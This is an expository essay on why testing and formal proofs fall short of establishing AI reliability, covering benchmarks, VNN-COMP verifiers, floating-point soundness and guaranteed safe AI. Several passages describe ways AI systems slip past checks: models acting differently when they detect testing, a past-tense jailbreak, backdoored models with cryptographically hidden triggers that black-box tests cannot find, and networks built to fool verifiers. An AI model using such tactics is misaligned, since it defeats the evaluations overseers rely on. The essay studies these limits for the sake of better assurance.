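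Ten thousand clean trials provide almost no evidence about whether a system meets a billion-hour target. That result is almost equally likely whether the system fails slightly more or slightly less than once in a billion, so the assessor finishes with practically the same confidence as before. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relax assumptions about the prior and the independence of tests, but this doesn't make up for the missing data.

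Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and found their message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers could be trusted. The laboratory judges the classifier's answers against pathologists' labels. If the pathologists mislabel one patch in 1,000, even a billion test patches cannot by themselves show that the classifier errs much less often than that. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

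### Why scores fail to carry over

All these calculations assume that later cases resemble the test cases. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), whose framework Grote and colleagues summarise, call a model robust if its performance stays reasonably stable when something specified changes, such as the hospital that supplies the slides. A claim of robustness must therefore specify which changes it covers and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish four causes of lost robustness, and an ordinary test on randomly chosen held-out cases can miss all of them.

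In a natural distribution shift, background conditions change. For the tumour classifier, a new scanner or batch of stain is such a change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus mutated so much that many of its early symptoms no longer helped predict infection. A model that relied on those symptoms would have become less accurate even though the model itself had not changed.

A model can also cause a shift through its own use, an effect called performativity. Forecasts of an epidemic influence decisions about lockdowns, which change the course of the epidemic. Or suppose a hospital's model warns that certain patients are about to deteriorate, and nurses treat them in time. Because those patients don't deteriorate, good warnings will look like false alarms in the hospital's records. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it may learn that the warning signs are harmless. The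 developers could not have drawn test cases from this new distribution beforehand, because it did not exist until staff began to act on the warnings.

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Some models have learned to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Held-out images from the same source carry the same annotations, so the shortcut raises the test score, but the model fails at a hospital whose staff don't annotate their images. Grote and colleagues think it can be hard to tell a shortcut from a useful clue, except in obvious cases like this one, because people often don't know enough about what causes what.

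Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, often with changes too small for a person to notice. A common explanation is that networks rely on features that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. A test score weights inputs by how often they occur, so it barely reflects the rare failures that an attacker searches for. If one in a billion possible small alterations to a patch fools the classifier, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a program that searches for it might find it quickly.

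Different causes of failure call for different tests. Testing a model on slides from another hospital can expose a natural shift or a shortcut, but a deliberate search is better at finding adversarial inputs. Researchers have to study people and the model together to learn what happens once people act on its outputs. Genin and Grote argued in 2021 that this would ideally mean randomised clinical trials, although such trials raise methodological problems for learned models. Mathematical methods can predict shifts, but their proofs hold only under simplified conditions, so developers mostly proceed by trial and error. They combine expert knowledge, data from other sources and repeated retraining, and some add software to detect shifts during use.

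### The evaluation gap in general-purpose models

A hospital can sample the kind of patches its classifier will be given, but the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, cannot sample the model's future uses, because people will ask it for almost anything. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the 10,000 questions in a benchmark were i.i.d. draws from some larger collection, the 1.4-point margin would apply to further questions from that collection, but not to what users ask.

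The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. One reason it gives is that some benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score.

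Models can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models were given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Another study found unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting with models that had done well on benchmarks. The assessment doesn't give the rate of such answers, so the finding doesn't show how common they were.

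Testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. Researchers bypassed some models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Companies supplement benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. A red team can adapt to the model it is testing and may find problems that no fixed set of questions would reveal. But its attempts are not a random sample, so a search that finds no failures doesn't support a claim about the failure rate in the way that 3,000 random trials without a failure do. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a lack of discovered risks as evidence that the risks are low, since flaws often go undetected, especially when a red team has limited access or resources.

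### What black-box tests cannot settle

Srivastava (2026) states part of this problem as a theorem in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. In a black-box evaluation, the tester sees a model's outputs but not its internals. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on inputs called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test distribution but at least a share δ of the cases in use. On triggers, the two models' outputs are completely different and their average losses differ by *L*, with losses ranging from 0 to 1. The tester draws *m* i.i.d. test inputs and sees nothing from actual use.

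However the tester estimates the risk in use, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The theorem holds because, with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, the test contains no triggers and the two models produce the same record. Their true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so any estimate based on that record must be wrong about one of them. Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test cases but 20% of cases in use, and the unsafe model always fails on them while the safe model never does. A test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no triggers. By the theorem, the tester's estimate will be off by at least 4.5 points on average for one of the models. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but its 1.4-point margin applies only to the test distribution.

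More random testing raises the chance of finding a trigger. If triggers make up 0.1% of the test distribution, a tester needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the same 3/*n* rule.

The results are weaker for testers who choose their own inputs. Srivastava scatters the triggers so that every input has the same small chance of being one. This makes triggers rare in use as well, so the guaranteed error is at most ε*L*/4, which is tiny. Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common in use but practically impossible for testers to find. Someone in the setting where the model is used holds a secret key for making triggers, and the tester has neither the key nor any way to compute the model's check for triggers. The paper is also unpolished. One extension of the result for testers who choose their inputs contains a formula that gives zero in the case where it should reproduce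 the original bound. The theorem about random test cases doesn't depend on that formula.

Some of the assumptions describe ordinary situations. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly on clear roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. Snow can be rare in testing and common in use without anyone planting anything in the car. But the developers know that snow exists, so they can test the car in it. The theorem doesn't cover a tester who can guess which conditions matter and collect cases from them.

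It is less realistic to assume that the unsafe model matches a safe one perfectly everywhere else. A car that drives badly in snow may also drive slightly badly in heavy rain, which would warn testers. Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden triggers, so such models can exist, but Srivastava says the theorems don't imply that ordinary training produces them. The theorems show that test outputs alone cannot rule out such a model, so anyone who considers one unlikely must have other grounds.

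As a remedy, Srivastava proposes a probe, a program that reads a network's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to activate a trigger. If testers know how often the probe is wrong, they can correct for its errors and estimate the risk. But the calculation also requires a random sample of inputs from actual use, and before release the developers can only guess what those inputs will be.

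## What does a proof about a neural network establish?

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can miss the inputs on which it fails. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a program with access to its weights can sometimes prove a property of its output for every input in a region, including inputs that almost never occur. Such a program is called a verifier, and it is sound if every property it reports as proven is true of the network it analysed.

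### Every input in a region

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a region *D* of inputs and a specification for the outputs. The verifier must decide whether *f*(*x*) meets the specification for every *x* in *D*. An input in *D* whose output breaks the specification is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the answer is no.

A common specification is local robustness. For a patch *x*\* that the laboratory's classifier has already labelled, the region contains every patch whose colour values all lie within a small distance ε of those in *x*\*. The specification is that the classifier gives all of these patches the same label. A classifier usually computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires that the score for the label of *x*\* minus the score for any other label never fall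 below zero. A patch of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the region contains up to 3<sup>27,648</sup> patches, far too many to test one by one.

Specifications can also come from the rules of a task. ACAS Xu is a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Researchers study a version made of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A rule might require that "no turn needed" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. This rule covers a range of situations, not just inputs close to one recorded case.

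In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such rules with a verifier called Reluplex. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), checking them took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The competition now uses 186 checks based on these rules as a standard exercise and allows just under two minutes for each.

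### Calculating bounds by hand

Most verifiers work by calculating limits on the output. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A very small network of this kind is

*y* = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>).

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> range from 0.9 to 1.1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> from 0.4 to 0.6, and suppose the specification is that *y* always exceeds 0.65.

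Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each step of the formula. The sum *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The lower limit for *y* is the smallest sum minus the largest difference, 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. This is below 0.65, so interval propagation doesn't prove the specification.

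It is still true. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so *y* equals 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is never below 0.8. Interval propagation can't prove this because it treats the sum and the difference as unrelated. It combines the smallest sum, which requires *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 0.9, with the largest difference, which requires *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 1.1, but *x*<sub>1</sub> can't have both values at once.

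One remedy is to split the region at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1.0. In the lower half, the sum is at least 1.3 and the difference at most 0.6, so *y* is at least 0.7. In the upper half, the sum is at least 1.4 and the difference at most 0.7, so *y* is again at least 0.7. The halves cover the whole region, so *y* always exceeds 0.65. Harder specifications need more pieces, and proving that *y* exceeds 0.79 this way would take 21 equal pieces. The choice of input to split also matters. Splitting *x*<sub>2</sub> would not help, because the half with the smaller values would still give a limit of 0.6.

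Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. The *x*<sub>1</sub> terms then cancel, which leaves 2*x*<sub>2</sub> and the exact limit of 0.8 without any splitting. This gets harder when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, because no single straight line describes the ReLU. Verifiers then use linear bounds, straight lines that stay above or below the ReLU over the whole range.

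Suppose *x*<sub>2</sub> ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 instead. The difference *z* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> now runs from −0.3 to 0.3, and over that range ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 0.3)/2. Substituting this line gives

*y* ≥ 0.5*x*<sub>1</sub> + 1.5*x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.15,

which is at least 1.5. Intervals alone would give 1.4, and the true minimum is 1.6. The verifier can close the remaining gap by treating the two signs of *z* separately. If *z* is positive, *y* is 2*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 1.6. If *z* is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero and *y* is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 1.7.

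Branch and bound combines these techniques. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they show whether the property holds. Otherwise it splits the region, or splits on the sign of a ReLU's input, and calculates new bounds for each part, until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools have converged on branch and bound with linear bounds, run on graphics processors.

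### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier is complete if it proves every property that is true. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proven" is complete. Interval propagation without splitting is incomplete, as the example shows. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete in exact arithmetic, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear formula, which the verifier can check exactly.

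Verification is difficult because the inputs to *k* ReLUs can have up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Usually many of the signs can't change within the region, which leaves the verifier far fewer cases to check, but probably no method is always fast.

The reason is that a ReLU can do logic. In a famous problem called 3-SAT, someone is given a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

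ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

is 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it fails. A network can add up such terms to count the failed conditions, and further ReLUs can rule out values between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the claim "at least one condition always fails" is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 networks built on this principle, each with a single hidden layer.

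A fast and complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with many other problems that have no known fast method. A proposed counterexample is also easy to check, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to the Reluplex paper. The result concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are hard.

### What verifiers manage in competition

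VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which researchers compare verifiers. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew. The competition used 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and nine extended benchmarks with less support. The networks ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, though. Some problems for the largest network, an image classifier, allowed only one pixel to change. Another benchmark included an image generator with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

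The 2025 winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the regular problems, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The runner-up solved 2,437, and the others solved between 1,101 and 2,092. In 2026 the competition grew to 13 tools, entered by eleven teams, and had 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 regular problems. The table shows how the four best tools and a deliberately simple one called SuperSimple did on them.

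| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of regular problems solved | Answers judged wrong or lacking a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, partly because almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 adjustable numbers. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries two ways of calculating linear bounds, the second of which adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds. It solved nearly half the problems without any splitting. But the organisers also included problems that people had selected for being hard, so the 94% isn't an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a typical network.

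### Settling disputes between verifiers

Nobody knows the right answer to most of these problems in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the second must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check whether the output breaks the specification. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

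In 2025, some counterexamples broke the specification on one computer but not on another because of differences in rounding. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within a millionth of breaking the specification. The tolerance did not change the winner, but it raised the number of wrong answers charged to one tool, SobolBox, from 55 to 437. SobolBox samples many inputs and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer says that such answers are not sound.

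The rules changed in 2026 to require that a counterexample lie exactly within the input region. If its output only comes within a ten-thousandth of breaking the specification, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to overrule another tool's proof.

The procedure can catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems whose answers are known. One is the set of logic problems described above, and the other contains counterexamples that its designers planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) also constructed problems with known answers. In widely used verifiers, they found a programming bug and several faults in the handling of numerical tolerances.

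A valid proof doesn't depend on a sample that could be unlucky, but people usually have only a verifier's report that it found a proof, and a verifier is a program that can have bugs. For example, Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was produced by two developers in two months with an AI coding assistant. The competition found no wrong answers from it, but a test result can't rule out bugs. It would be better if verifiers wrote out their proofs so that a simpler program could check them. Research on this is growing, and Ladner and colleagues describe making it compulsory as a long-term goal.

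### Transformers and language models

Today's language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than networks built mainly from sums and ReLUs because they contain more complicated functions. The competition has a benchmark with two transformers that classify small images. Its designers kept them to two and three layers, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, and replaced one standard component with another. The models label about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with seven billion weights is about 90,000 times the size of the larger one.

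Another benchmark, safeNLP, uses medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. It includes variants of each sentence that are meant to preserve its meaning, for example with characters or words changed. A language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence, and the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

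A proof here covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. If a user phrases the question in a way that nobody tried, the language model might place it outside the box. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen text before a larger system handles it, which is a more modest aim than verifying the larger system.

Research in the field goes beyond the competition. Ladner and colleagues cite nine earlier projects on verifying language software and a recent one aimed at large GPT models. Scale is one obstacle, and the lack of a specification is another. Even a perfect verifier needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write "the answer is true" as a condition on a network's output numbers.

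### What lies outside the proof

The regions in image benchmarks are small. One benchmark tests classifiers for indoor robots against camera movements, including shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A proof about such a region does not cover a camera that someone has knocked out of place. Likewise, if the laboratory proves that its classifier is stable around 10,000 known patches, it learns nothing from the proofs alone about a patch from a new patient, which will differ from every known patch by far more than a step or two in each colour value.

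Developers can estimate how often such proofs will be available for new images. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to verify. One sorts small photographs into ten categories and labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to two steps in each colour value would make the label wrong. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, labelled only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

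The verifier produced a proof for each test image counted in the 66.0%, but expecting a similar share among new images is a statistical inference, with the same 1.4-point margin and the same assumptions as any other score on 10,000 cases.

People have tried to define regions that match realistic changes. In one benchmark, a second network generates distorted versions of an image, and the verifier tries to prove that a classifier labels all of them correctly. A laboratory could do the same with changes in stain. The proof would then cover every stain variation the generator can produce from a given range of settings. But the generator is also a learned model, and the laboratory would need evidence from real slides to tell whether those variations include the next batch of stain.

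When a network has few inputs, a verifier can sometimes cover every situation the network is supposed to handle, as in a benchmark of nine control tasks with two to six inputs. The proof then holds even for unseen inputs, as long as they are within the stated range. The benchmark's specifications also include a mathematical description of the machine that the network controls, so whether the proof covers the network's real effects depends on how accurate that description is.

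A classifier can also be stable without being correct. A program that answers "no tumour" for every patch passes every test of local robustness, because changing a patch never changes its answer. If pathologists have labelled a patch correctly and the classifier agrees, a proof of robustness shows that the classifier is also correct on nearly identical patches, provided the changes are too small to alter the true diagnosis. For a new, unlabelled patch, the verifier can show only that the classifier's answer is stable.

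The proof can still rule out triggers that tests could miss. If a trigger of the kind Srivastava describes lies inside the region, a sound verifier won't certify the region, however rare the trigger is. An attacker would have to place the trigger outside the regions the verifier checks, or exploit a difference between the network the verifier analysed and the one that runs.

### The network that actually runs

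Such differences exist because verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, while computers store numbers with limited precision. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number formula, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness.

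In exact arithmetic, 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>53</sup> equals 1. The common double-precision format has no number between 2<sup>53</sup> and 2<sup>53</sup> + 2, so a computer that uses it and adds from left to right rounds 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 to 2<sup>53</sup>, then subtracts 2<sup>53</sup> and gets 0. If it calculates 2<sup>53</sup> − 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 instead, it gets 1. A proof that the output is at least 1 would therefore be correct for the formula in exact arithmetic but wrong for a computer that uses the first order.

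A neural network adds long lists of numbers, and because of rounding, the result can depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the computer handles at once, and on parallel hardware it can vary from one run to the next. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate answer about the network's mathematical formula.

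Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. Some of these networks labelled 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. Every verifier failed to detect the problem in some of the networks, so none was practically sound.

These networks were built to fool verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network would fail badly when moved to another computer. But smaller failures can occur in networks that weren't built for that purpose. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for errors in a verifier's results on image classifiers that had been through robust training, without altering the classifiers. They searched for cases where the network came very close to changing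 its answer, and found pairs of images that a real implementation labeled differently even though the verifier had ruled out any change of label.

How much this matters therefore depends on who might exploit it. A laboratory that trained its own classifier and faces no attacker mainly has to worry about borderline cases. A hospital that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, relying on a verifier's approval, is exposed to the more serious failure. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a verifier's settings won't fix this, because a fix must account accurately or cautiously for the arithmetic in both the verifier and the running network.

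### Proving things about the deployed version

One reply is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which neighbouring values are evenly spaced, instead of the usual floating-point format, in which the spacing grows with the size of the values. The sum above then comes out as 1 in any order, if the format has room for all the numbers involved. Multiplication still causes rounding errors, but a verifier can bound them. Szász and colleagues accept that this allows practically sound verification. The laboratory would first have to convert its network, and both the proof and the accuracy test would have to apply to the converted network.

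Another option is to keep floating-point numbers and control the computing environment. If the computer always uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations, interval propagation that follows exactly those steps gives sound bounds on the deployed output. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums, where the problem arises. If the order isn't fixed, the verifier has to allow for the worst possible order, and they suspect that finding that order is itself NP-hard.

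A third approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the formula behind it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification problems written in ordinary C and tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The problems range from single mathematical functions to full networks with up to 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP have.

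Each of these replies narrows what the guarantee covers. A proof about the formula applies, at least in theory, wherever someone installs the network. A proof about one program on one kind of processor holds for what actually runs there, but whenever the hospital replaces the processor or updates the software library, it has to repeat the proof or show that nothing relevant has changed.

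## Can proof cover effects in the world or each single output?

The proofs in the last section cover only a network's output, but a hospital cares what happens to its patients after the software marks a slide. Some researchers hope to extend proof to such effects. Others would leave the model unproven and check each output separately. Both groups face doubts that critics of program verification raised decades ago.

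### The dispute over program verification

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that people would come to believe proofs about programs the way they come to believe mathematical proofs. Mathematicians rarely believe an important theorem just because someone has written a proof. They read the proof, lecture on it, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in other work, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a large program meets its specification is long, dull and concerns only that program, so hardly anyone will read it.

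Defenders of verification can answer that computers can check proofs that people would find too tedious to read. If a small, well-studied program checks every step, people still need to read that program and the specification, but not the proof. They can also point to the record of verified code. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which teams attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained verified components. Those components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks.

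James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in 1988, arguing that a proof can cover a program only as an abstract object, not the physical machine that runs it. A proof that a sorting program sorts every list applies to any machine that follows the instructions exactly, but whether a particular computer does so is an empirical question. This matters in practice because, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges, attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

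Defenders of proof usually argue that it still rules out mistakes in the instructions and leaves only the assumption that the hardware works. Every program on the same kind of chip shares that assumption, so engineers can test it thoroughly once. Bridge builders also calculate with idealised models, and few people would call those calculations worthless. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Materials and inspections presumably improved too.

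Fetzer's objection therefore matters more when the abstraction differs more from the thing it describes. The differences are small for a processor, and engineers have studied them closely. They are much larger for a patient, a busy road or an economy.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs, or at least strict limits on probability, that cover an AI system's effects. Their proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

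A verifier needs a world model to prove anything about a network's effects in the world. Without one, it can only relate the network's inputs to its outputs, such as a patch to a label. Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that using the tumour classifier will delay treatment for at most one cancer patient in 1,000. The specification would have to define a delay, and the world model would have to cover staining, scanning, how often pathologists overrule the software and what they do when it marks nothing. One of the paper's examples is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would have to describe human physiology and the environmental causes of disease.

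Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
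| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: a pool of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with learned components for some human concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests | 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has left uncovered; 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

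The highest level for world models uses no model at all. A proof that a sorting program sorts is at this level, because its specification is only about lists. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes ordinary testing and red-teaming. But a level-9 proof based on a level-1 simulator would be only as trustworthy as the simulator.

A specification can be easier to write for a whole system than for one of its components. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but an engineer can define a collision between a car and a person without specifying the car's image classifier. It is still hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because someone would have to define harm and the world model would have to predict what people do with the advice. An easily measured substitute may match people's judgements of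 harm in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the proposal still depends on an empirical claim, because somebody must show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers a similar objection from Andrew Dickson, which applies Fetzer's objection to a whole mission instead of one computer. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the physical process of landing.

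The essay replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, it might specify that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its value. Such a model is a sound overapproximation if it includes everything that can really happen, even if it also includes much that can't. This also answers Dickson's complaint that nobody could measure a system's starting conditions completely, because setting a limit on a quantity often doesn't require exact measurements.

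Suppose a car's world model includes pedestrians moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The model doesn't need to predict where anyone will walk, because the car can avoid every place a pedestrian could reach. But someone running at 6 metres per second breaks the assumption. Raising the limit to 10 metres per second would cover almost everyone, but the car would have to allow for anyone within 20 metres reaching its path within two seconds, and in a city it would hardly move. A more cautious model is more likely to be true, but it limits what the car can safely do. Engineers still need observations of real pedestrians to choose the limit.

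Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about a model can enter the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of them. The system will then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a robot that acts once a second, with ε at one in 10,000, this gives about 70% over an hour but only 0.02% over a day. These are lower limits, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. A 99% guarantee for a day would need an ε of about one in 8.6 million. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without failures, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 26 million independent steps without an error in the model, or 300 days of observation. The value of ε has to come from such observation, so it depends on all the assumptions that testing involves.

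Dickson also doubts that guarantees could last for more than short periods, and complains that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. The essay responds that a proof can establish a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of overheating". It also argues that short guarantees can be useful if a system can switch to a verified fallback, and that a monitor can trigger the switch when observations disagree with the model. The monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement early enough for the fallback to work.

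Good predictions are not enough to make a model suitable for this purpose. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes learning that poor visibility is associated with collisions from knowing how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. Drivers may slow down in fog, for instance, so past records could understate the danger to a car that doesn't. The essay in defence of guaranteed safe AI mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot played well, but the essay concedes that there was no certified limit on the error this simplification introduced. The example is therefore better evidence that rough models are useful than that they can provide guarantees.

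The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Supporters have proposed machines that make DNA but provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't yet understand what all human DNA does, and that such a proof would need far more science than exists. The essay proposes a narrower test, which would show that a virus cannot infect people by modeling each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that none lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which the essay accepts for the sake of caution. It would take far less work than simulating a human body, but it still relies on biologists knowing every way into a cell and predicting correctly which proteins bind. It also wouldn't cover sequences that do harm in other ways, such as a gene for a toxin.

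Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Dickson suggests cryptographic authentication, but accepts that users would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Supporters reply more generally that every approach to safety assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the possible threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. A formal model is better when the domain is well understood, because a verifier can find combinations of events that a person would overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate world model must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to understand only one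 plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover all of them.

The essay considerably narrows the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, presenting it as suited to domains with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not as promising for chatbots.

### What ARIA has built so far

The largest test of these ideas is a programme, initially directed by Dalrymple, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

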